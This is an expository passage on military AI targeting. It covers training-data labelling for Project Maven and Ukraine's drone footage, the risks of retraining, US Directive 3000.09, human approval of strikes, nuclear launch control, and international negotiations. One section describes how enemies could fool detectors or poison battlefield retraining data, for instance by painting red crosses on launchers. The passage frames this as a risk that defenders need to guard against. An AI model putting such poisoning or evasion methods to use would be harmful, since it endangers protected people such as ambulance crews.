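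Once the software passes its tests, units start using it, and it logs each object it flagged, its confidence score and what the operator did. Analysts then review a sample of the video, which has to include stretches where the software flagged nothing, or they won't find the launchers it missed. They correct the labels, engineers retrain the network, and the test authority repeats the old tests alongside new ones, because a network that improves on one kind of picture can get worse on another.

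### What the labels decide

Some choices in the labelling guide look clerical but have military or legal consequences. If labellers mark burnt-out tanks as tanks, drones will waste explosives on wrecks. If the only classes are "military vehicle" and "civilian vehicle", labellers will put an army ambulance in the same class as a lorry full of shells, although the law of war protects the ambulance. The label "infantry" covers soldiers who are attacking, but also those it is illegal to attack because they are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

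A commander can set a stricter confidence threshold before a mission, but this will not restore a distinction missing from the labels. If the labels mark ambulances only as military vehicles, the network may correctly classify one as a military vehicle with 99 per cent confidence and still not identify it as an ambulance. The people who write the labelling guide therefore need to know how the army will use the software, and they probably need a lawyer. They should also allow the answer "can't tell". Otherwise the training set will record a labeller's guess about a blurred shape in the same way as a confident answer.

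### Project Maven's labels

Project Maven began in April 2017 with a team of six, who had only months to put into use software that could find objects in drone video. Allen (2017) reports that people individually labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. The team needed so many images because the software had to work at different altitudes, viewing angles and image resolutions, and with different numbers of objects in view. At a minute per image, labelling the first 150,000 would take 2,500 hours, and labelling a million would take nearly 17,000.

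The team gave early versions of the software to analysts before the data set was finished. These analysts knew the video from the campaign against Islamic State, and their feedback helped the developers catch mistakes quickly. Analysts began using the first algorithms on real missions in early December 2017. A week into combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. That figure doesn't distinguish missed vehicles from false alerts.

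The Intercept (2019) reported that crowd workers did initial labelling for Maven through websites that paid as little as $1 an hour, and that some did not know they were helping a Pentagon drone project. A crowd worker can outline a car as well as an analyst can, but one who doesn't know the purpose of the work has no reason to object if a category mixes ambulances with ammunition lorries.

Labelling has since become a large business. In 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now runs much of Maven, sought bids for a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over a maximum of seven years. NGA (2024) said that Maven's vision algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling". Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company, won the contract in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). The contract's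 maximum value is about ten times Allen's figure of roughly $70 million for the cost of the original Maven project, though the contract also covers other programmes.

### Ukraine's footage

Ukraine has years of footage from a war between two large armies that both use drones. Its defence ministry's Avengers Labs platform lets companies train models on 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most of the data come from DELTA, the military's battle-management system, and the ministry keeps adding more, according to its *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

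Far more footage exists than anyone has labelled. DW puts the total at over two million hours, with more than five terabytes arriving every day. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would make about 56 hours of video. Labellers don't need every frame, but somebody has to choose which ones to use. If they are looking for tanks, they may skip frames showing ambulances or families in cars, which the software also has to learn to leave alone.

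The ministry says a detection system trained on this data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry does not say how it counted the targets. If it counted only those that people had labelled, the total omits vehicles that nobody noticed, and the true share is lower. The figure also excludes false alerts, so a system that often mistook tractors for military vehicles could still reach 70 per cent.

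The effect of a labelling mistake depends on whether an operator or the drone picks the target. The mistake can mislead an operator, but if the drone finds its own target in an assigned area, as Ukraine's middle-strike drones do, there may be no operator looking at the target.

In March 2026, Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies for training drone AI (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Germany made an agreement in April, and in August Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). By late September, the British defence ministry was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. DW describes the allies' access as "direct", but the Ukrainian ministry says that it anonymises the data and delays their release to protect soldiers,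 and that British companies work inside a secure system from which they cannot download the data set (Livingstone, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026).

A second Ukrainian platform, Brave1 Dataroom, holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, service members collect the images, and companies use them to train, test and validate their own models. Having companies do much of the testing is quick, but they have an interest in a good result.

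In June 2026, more than 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine went into a training data set for NATO and Ukrainian users, according to *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026). The company behind the project is Enabled Intelligence (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*), which also holds the American labelling contract. Russia has announced a similar platform, and the state outlet Sputnik reports in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) that more than 40 organisations have joined.

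### A better average that hides a worse region

Suppose an army uses one vehicle detector in two regions. In the forested north, the software misses many military vehicles parked under trees. Engineers add thousands of northern pictures of lorries half hidden by branches to the training data and retrain the software. In the south, where there is little fighting, farmers park trailers in the shade of their orchards, and the retrained software mistakes many of these for military lorries. The table shows one week's results for 2,000 vehicles in each region, of which 400 are military in the north and 20 in the south.

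| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| North: military vehicles missed | 160 | 40 |
| North: false alerts | 16 | 32 |
| South: military vehicles missed | 2 | 1 |
| South: false alerts | 20 | 99 |
| **Overall accuracy** | **95.0%** | **95.7%** |

The update has raised overall accuracy, and an engineer who looks only at that number will send it to every unit. But in the south, false alerts have increased fivefold. Before the update, 18 of 38 southern alerts were right, and now 19 of 118 are. Southern reviewers have three times as many alerts to check, nearly all of them farm trailers. If a drone attacks without review, farmers will die because of a correction made for a forest elsewhere.

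The average hides this because the north, where so many vehicles had been missed, had more room to improve. It also counts a missed lorry and a false alert as equally bad, which few people would accept if the false alert leads to an attack. The test authority could catch the problem by requiring separate results for each region and refusing any update that makes one region's results much worse. The engineers could then add pictures of southern trailers, labelled as harmless, or give each region its own version. Separate versions are easy to build but need separate tests, and a unit that moves south has to remember to change its software.

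### Labels that copy the machine

Labelling is faster when the current software draws the boxes and people correct them, but this can pass the software's errors on to the next version. Suppose a batch of pictures contains 1,000 launchers and the software marks 900. A tired labeller approves those boxes and adds 20 of the 100 that the software missed. The other 80 stay unmarked in the training set, so the next version is trained to treat them as background.

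If labellers prepare the test pictures the same way, the test will not show the problem. The answer key will contain only 920 launchers, and the software will find 900 of them, so it will score 98 per cent even though it finds only 90 per cent of the launchers in the pictures. To avoid this, some labellers should mark the test pictures from scratch, without seeing the software's boxes. That costs more per picture, but a test set is much smaller than a training set.

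Corrections from operators in combat have a similar weakness. An operator may dismiss an alert because the vehicle is a tractor, because it is out of range, or because the screen is full. If the log records all three as "not a target", retraining will teach the software to classify distant launchers as harmless. Approvals are unreliable as well. An operator who accepts an alert after a few seconds has mostly repeated the software's classification, and counting that as a confirmed example makes the software more confident without new evidence. Separate buttons for "wrong object" and "not now" would help a little, but it would help more if analysts later rechecked a sample of the decisions away from combat, using other sensors.

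### New conditions and deliberate deception

A network can fail when the pictures change in ways a person would hardly notice. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that had learned to find a single missile from an oblique angle. When it had to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps a quarter of the time. Its confidence score was still 90 per cent, so an operator who relied on that score would have had no warning of the errors.

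Sharing data between countries makes such changes more likely. Antoniuk reports that the first technology from Britain's agreement with Ukraine should go to a British defence site, partly to protect bases from protesters. Data from the Ukrainian front can't contain many protesters or dog walkers, so British engineers will presumably have to add their own examples.

An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes how engineers spent six days training a detector on US Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two hid under a cardboard box, giggling. A human guard would have noticed the box, but the software had learned what walking people look like.

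Other attacks are invisible to people. Allen warns of tiny changes to an image that reliably fool a vision system, and of enemies who "poison" the training data. An army that retrains on battlefield footage lets its enemy influence what the software learns without breaking into a computer. If the enemy paints red crosses on some of its launchers, and engineers retrain on images correctly labeled as launchers, the software may learn that a red cross indicates a launcher. This would put real ambulances in danger. Checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because every label is accurate. Engineers would have to include plenty of real ambulances in both the training and the test pictures.

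### When an update surprises the operator

Operators learn where a system tends to go wrong, but an update can make that knowledge out of date overnight.

Suppose the old version of a detector gets 10 identifications in 100 wrong, all at dusk. Its operators have learned to double-check at dusk and catch 9 of the 10. The new version gets only 5 in 100 wrong, but the mistakes can happen at any time of day, and the operators catch 1. The software makes half as many mistakes, but 4 now go uncaught instead of 1.

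In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran experiments in which people decided when to accept a computer's advice. They found that an update that made the computer more accurate could make the person and computer perform worse together, if the new version made errors in cases where people had learned to trust the old one. The participants weren't soldiers in combat, but soldiers have less time to notice that a familiar system has changed. The researchers proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Engineers can train for compatibility as well as accuracy, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat.

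An illustrated list of the errors a new version introduces and corrects would probably help operators more than a version number and an accuracy score. They also need time to practise with the new version, which they won't get if another one arrives the next day.

### Daily updates and retesting

The case for fast updates is strong in wartime. Suppose drones film 50 launchers a day and normally recognise 45, until the enemy adopts a new paint scheme and the number drops to 30. Each day without an update lets another 15 launchers escape. A careful two-week test would let 210 escape, and by then the enemy may have changed the paint again.

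But a short test can't show that errors are rare. If software makes no false matches on *n* harmless vehicles, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its false-match rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 1,000, they need 3,000 harmless vehicles with no false matches, and the vehicles have to resemble those the drones will meet. Repeating the test for each of four seasons in three regions would take 36,000 vehicles. A computer can check that many stored pictures in minutes, but collecting new ones for every update would take far longer than a day, and the old ones become less useful each time the engineers see the results.

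US policy requires both speed and testing when a weapon's AI is updated. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main directive on autonomous weapons, requires testers to confirm that the AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". After the initial operational tests, further changes must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools where feasible and look for new operating states, meaning new ways the system can behave, which may need their own tests. The military must also monitor whether changes in the weapon or its surroundings call for more testing, so a new kind of camouflage could require a retest even if the software hasn't changed.

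Scharre led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), he notes that the old text prescribed how to test software, while the new one leaves the methods open because the technology changes so quickly. That is sensible, but the quality of a retest then depends heavily on the people who choose the method.

If an autonomous weapon needed senior approval, a changed version needs it again when its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". If each daily update changes the software's output for a different 1 per cent of objects, no single update looks substantial, but after 50 days the output has changed for half of all objects. Testers can detect this accumulated change by comparing each version with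 the approved one instead of the previous day's.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. These rules may change, because the president told the Pentagon in a memorandum to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

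An army could ease the conflict between releasing updates quickly and testing them thoroughly by running the new version alongside the old one on live video, without acting on the new version's output. If the two disagree about 2 per cent of 10,000 objects, analysts have 200 cases to examine, which takes a little over three hours at a minute each. They won't find the mistakes that both versions make, but they will find most of what the update changed. The army could then release the update first to units where a person checks every target, and later to drones that attack alone. A night's checking may be enough for an update that only corrects for a paint scheme, but one that adds a new class of target should get the two weeks.

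The directive covers only weapon systems, so it probably doesn't apply to software such as Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't fire weapons. A retrained model that wrongly adds 80 farm trailers to a target list can do as much harm as one inside a drone if the people checking the list are in a hurry.

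## Decisions reserved for people

People keep some decisions because machines make them badly, and others because they think no machine should make them, however good it gets. For example, retraining can make software better at recognising a missile launcher, but an army may still want a person to decide whether to attack it.

### What a machine cannot do and what it may not do

These two reasons lead to different rules. Suppose an army requires an officer to approve every attack near a village because its software mistakes one tractor in 50 for a launcher. If a later version mistakes only one in 50,000 in tests on similar villages, the army has little reason to keep the rule. But if the army made the rule because it wants someone who can stand trial to answer for each death, that reason remains however accurate the software becomes.

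To find out why people object to a machine making a decision, one can ask whether they would still object if it made the decision ten times better than the officer. Hardly anyone would object to a machine steering a drone in a crosswind, but many would object to one launching a nuclear missile.

The argument that some decisions must stay with people because machines can't make them has weakened as AI has improved. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A decade ago, it was fairly safe to say that no computer could weigh the two. Software can now estimate how many people are in a building, and a language model can write a plausible argument about what destroying a bridge would achieve. But nobody has agreed how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, so a machine's answer would depend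 on somebody's judgment about that number. An army can reasonably insist that an officer make that judgment and answer for it. This is an argument about who is permitted to decide, and an army that bases it on what machines can't do will lose its justification when they become able to make the comparison.

### Building a reserved decision into a weapon

A written rule alone doesn't stop a weapon that can fire without consent. Suppose a brigade lets its drones attack launchers in open country, but only the brigade commander may approve an attack within 500 metres of a hospital. The brigade has to put that restriction in its orders and build it into its equipment.

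The orders should name the commander and a deputy, because requiring only "a human" leaves the decision to whoever is at the screen. If the commander and the deputy can each answer nine requests in ten, and their absences are unrelated, one request in 100 goes unanswered. Jamming could cut off both at once, so the real figure is probably higher.

The drone must then request the commander's approval. The request should show the vehicle, the hospital and the time left to decide, and any approval should cover only an attack on that vehicle, not the whole mission. The approval should also expire, because a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers two kilometres in two minutes, which is far enough to reach the hospital.

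A technical lock keeps the drone from attacking without an answer. For example, the warhead might stay unarmed until it receives a coded message that only the commander or the deputy can send. A line of code in the targeting software is a weaker lock because an update or a changed setting can remove it. In 2003, an officer removed the last barrier to firing Patriot's launchers by ordering them back to ready status.

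The system should record what the commander saw, which version of the software was running, and when the commander answered. It should keep refusals and unanswered requests as well as approvals, or nobody can tell whether the commander approves everything.

Finally, the brigade has to choose what a drone does when no one answers it. If the drone attacks by default, an enemy can take the decision away from the commander by jamming the link, as with the lost-link settings described earlier.

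Reserving these decisions for people means missing some targets. If 10 of every 100 requests to strike a vehicle go unanswered, and nine of those 10 vehicles are launchers, nine launchers may escape. An army that can't accept that loss would do better to delegate the decision to the system openly than to keep an approval step too short for anyone to consider the request.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

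The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that they do not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published version, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who fires a missile at four tanks crossing a bridge has selected the targets, while one who sends a drone to destroy any T-72 in a given area has left the drone to select them.

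The directive still classifies a weapon as autonomous if an operator can stop it but it needs no further input to attack, and calls it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Many people reserve "autonomous" for weapons that nobody supervises, and the Congressional Research Service's summary contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, so officials and critics can easily misunderstand each other.

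Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that its displays and training let operators exercise judgement.

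The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks, provided they select objects and not people as targets
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting objects
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of jamming

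The table applies these definitions to weapons like those in earlier sections, as if the Pentagon were considering them today. Its entries are interpretations of the text, not official rulings.

| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot marks a tank and the drone flies the last kilometre alone | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone attacks any T-72 it finds in a box | Autonomous | Yes |
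| The same drone, with an operator who can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Phalanx fires automatically at a missile approaching its ship | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Software suggests targets for a staff to approve | Probably not a weapon system | No |

The exemption for ship defence makes sense for the reasons that made Phalanx acceptable: there is little time to react, the area is small and few civilians are in it. The exemption for uncrewed vessels is harder to defend because it appears to allow a gun on an empty boat to fire at an approaching craft with people aboard, risking their lives to save a machine.

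The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", its best-known phrase. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require someone to approve each shot. It quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

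A fixed rule of one approval per shot would forbid Phalanx's automatic mode, so some flexibility is necessary. But the phrase sets no minimum level of judgement. In the earlier example of a drone's search area, a large box and a two-hour limit led to 128 times as many wrong matches as a small box and a 15-minute limit. A commander exercises judgement in choosing either set of limits, and a reviewer cannot determine from the phrase which level is appropriate.

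Another, more definite requirement is that a weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. Testers can check this by measuring time and location. They would find it much harder to check whether a weapon stops when refugees enter the permitted area before the time is up.

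The rules also don't cover mines or cyber weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that they don't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in drone strikes. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, Congress now requires notice within 30 days of any waiver of the senior review, including the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The public learns much less. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

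### A revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the military to adopt AI faster and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline was early September. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest published version. A 2023 law requires the secretary of defense to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so Congress should learn of a revision even if the Pentagon doesn't publish it.

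A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing, or restricted the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, which found that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's existing guidelines.

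Other critics want the directive to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would probably bring software like Maven under the directive. The proposal is sensible where staff approve whatever the software lists, but it would be excessive for a program that only sorts intelligence reports, and it would be hard to write a rule that separates the two.

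### Whether a supplier may set limits

The memorandum was partly a response to a dispute over who may reserve decisions for people. Anthropic, whose model Claude works with Maven, was willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon.

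Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he objected to them because today's frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Better tests could in principle settle that objection, but not the objection to mass surveillance, because more accurate software would make the surveillance more thorough.

The government's best argument for its authority is that voters can remove a president but not a software company's board, and that officers can't plan a campaign around terms of service that differ between suppliers and may change. A supplier that can alter its model also has a technical means of restricting its use. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith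 Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

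Suppliers do have grounds for setting limits on how their products are used, because they often know better than their customers where a product fails. An engine maker that states a maximum temperature isn't making defence policy, and an air force that ignores the figure will lose aircraft. A company may also decline to sell something it thinks will kill the wrong people. The argument for supplier limits is strongest for claims about reliability, which the government can check, and weaker when a supplier wants to keep a veto over lawful operations after a sale.

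A supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard because the government can buy from a competitor, and the memorandum encourages it to do so. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reports that the memorandum urges closer collaboration with AI companies as long as they comply with the Pentagon's demands. According to Small Wars Journal, agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that the memorandum also has terms on disabling, degrading or materially modifying AI systems. A lasting limit has to be set in law, because a company can rewrite its terms and a president can order a new directive in 90 days.

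### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons while setting rules for them. Much of the text came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also included parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) explains that Kelly's bill aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

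The draft would write the directive's review process into law and specify some of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, receive adequate data about it, and intervene or shut it down. The system would need a fail-safe that enables manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

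Some of these duties would be hard to meet in practice. A fail-safe that hands control to an operator does not work if an enemy has jammed the drone's radio link, so the drone would also need a safe default. A record can preserve the image, the confidence score and the threshold, but a neural network has no written rule to record as its "logic". The incident repository may be the most useful part, because there are too few shoot-downs to learn much from but there may be many near misses, such as the false missiles that other Patriot crews saw in 2003.

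The framework also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The same year's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

It is unclear how much of this survived. The committee reported its bill on 16 June and the House passed its own on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, though Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers published versions that day with differences still to settle. In the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the first two titles, on procurement and research, have section headings for autonomous defences against small drones and for the autonomy of uncrewed ships, but none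 that refers to the framework. The lack of a heading there is weak evidence that negotiators dropped the framework, because Congress put its recent reporting rules on Directive 3000.09 in a later part of the bill, with sections numbered above 1,000.

### Nuclear launch

The committee's draft would also forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The argument here is mostly about what machines should be allowed to decide, and governments built human control into their equipment long before modern AI. In the United States, only the president can order a launch, and no weapon is launched without a valid order. Officers check the order against secret codes, two of them must act together to fire a land-based missile, and many warheads have coded locks.

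Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister may instruct them to retaliate, not to retaliate, or to use their own judgement. A person still decides, but the prime minister has to give these instructions in advance, without knowing what the war would look like.

In 2019, the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build an automated nuclear response system, because faster missiles could leave a president too little time to act. But submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so the United States can threaten to retaliate without needing a president to decide within minutes.

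False alarms are the strongest reason to have a person decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Suppose a warning system produces a convincing false alarm once in 20 years, while a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. On average, 50 of every 51 alarms would be false. A machine that launched on every alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake after 20 years on average.

The committee's ban would cover only the launch decision, so a machine could still judge whether a warning of attack is real. In 1983, that was the job of a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, who had no authority to launch anything but had to judge warnings before they went up the chain of command. When a satellite system reported five American missiles, he judged the report false. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably caused it. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon made a broader commitment to keep a human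 in the loop for all actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as carrying it out. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that.

### What governments have agreed with each other

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, and since 2017 in a formal group of government experts. The group's draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining two terms that governments had argued over for years. The United States prefers "judgement", which a commander can exercise before launch, while many other states want "control", which suggests that a person keeps power over the weapon while it is operating. The qualifier "context-appropriate" allows different standards for Phalanx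 and a roaming drone, but it also allows each government to decide what its own context requires.

Even allies don't agree on the wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares their versions. British rules call for "appropriate human oversight", while a broader British policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO asks for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility.

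In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that its draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a new treaty. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The group's mandate required it to report to a review conference of the existing treaty's members in November 2026. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed a separate, nonbinding political declaration on responsible military AI, which began as an American initiative.

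The United States and China have reached narrower understandings. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but accounts of the meeting differ. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement.

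Even if both leaders said exactly what Bessent reported, "involved" is a low standard, since it would cover an officer who clicks through fifty targets. Neither side could easily check the other. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a drone waits for a person's answer before it attacks, and a software update could change that overnight. A shared statement might still be useful if it leads the two militaries to explain their defaults to each other, since each would then be less likely to mistake an automatic response for an ordered attack.

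### Blame without power

All these rules keep a person responsible, which can put the blame for a failure on someone who had little power to prevent it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, as the nearest person, absorbs the blame, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

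The tactical director in the F/A-18 shoot-down came close to this. An Army board recommended a reprimand, although other people had chosen the automatic mode and built the software that tracked a nonexistent missile. But people can also use the idea to excuse too much. If the Americans were right about the length of the tow cable, the gunnery officer on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* could have prevented the accident by checking where the jet was before ordering the gun to fire.

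Supporters of **meaningful human control** have taken this objection seriously. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013 to rule out operators who merely press a button when a light comes on. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later gave it two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting or not acting, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. By this test, the Phalanx operator in the earlier example who was too slow to stop the gun had no meaningful control at that moment, though the officer who switched it to automatic mode might have.

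The standard therefore forbids the kind of blame that Elish describes, if people apply it honestly. But governments can adopt the phrase without meeting the conditions. An approval step looks like control to outsiders, but the evidence on hasty reviews suggests it may hardly change what the machine does. Critics also complain, fairly, that nobody has said how much control is meaningful. However, "appropriate" is no clearer, and courts manage to apply vague words such as "reasonable" once they have enough cases.

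**Meaningful human command**, proposed in 2026 by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, moves the main responsibility from the operator to the commander, who answers for the decision to delegate. This suits weapons that nobody can steer after launch, and it puts responsibility on someone who had time to think. Criminal law supports this approach only partly. Commanders can be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that their troops were committing crimes and failed to stop them. But a drone can't commit a crime, so a court would have to look at the commander's own choice to use it.

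The same objection applies to commanders. A commander relies on error rates from a test authority, a labelling guide written by strangers and perhaps an update installed last night. If the software's real error rate was ten times the reported one, the commander may be as helpless as the operator was. The 2026 presidential memorandum makes this problem more serious, since it holds commanders at every level personally accountable for the obligations it describes while pressing the military to adopt AI faster. That is fair only to commanders who can refuse a system they don't trust without damaging their careers. When commanders can refuse, accountability does some good, because an officer who expects to answer for a weapon has a strong reason to ask how it was tested.

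The first argument for **prohibition** is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some weapons do. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban those that are too unpredictable and those that target people. Many supporters also object morally that a machine doesn't understand what it means to kill someone. Opponents reply that an artillery shell doesn't either, but a gunner chooses where the shell lands, whereas a roaming drone selects the person it attacks. The US government has argued against a ban on the grounds that automated targeting may be more accurate and harm fewer civilians. This could well be true of some weapons, in which case banning them would lead to more deaths.

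Prohibiting weapons that nobody could supervise removes the supervisors who would be blamed for them, but it might create others in the same position. If a treaty banned only weapons that attack without approval, an army could add an officer who approves every suggestion in a few seconds and takes the blame for mistakes. Such a ban would not have covered the strike on the school in Minab if people approved the target, as the reports suggest. A treaty would therefore need to regulate approval as well as prohibit some weapons, for example by setting the minimum information an approver must have and requiring a record of refusals.

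The military case for speed is decisive against a missile that arrives 82 seconds after it clears the horizon, and it has some force against an enemy who jams every communications link. In these cases, the right reply to Elish is to admit that the operator has no veto. If nobody can step in, the person who activates the weapon should be responsible for activating it, and the people who tested and approved it should be responsible for what they reported.

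But officials have more time to buy and approve weapons than operators have to act in an engagement. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to have the new command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. There may be good reasons to hurry, since rivals are building drones too, but another month of review doesn't put a ship in immediate danger the way a delay during a missile attack does. If officials cut testing short, they also make the supervisor's job harder, because faults that testing would have found appear in combat instead.

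Several people can be responsible for the same strike. A court or an inquiry can hold an operator to account for ignoring a clear warning, a commander for choosing too large a search area, and an official for waiving a test. A state can also pay compensation for what its forces did without finding an individual to punish. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Compensation doesn't reveal what went wrong, however. To find that out, investigators need the records that the Senate committee wanted weapons to keep.

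## Selecting, training and organising supervisors

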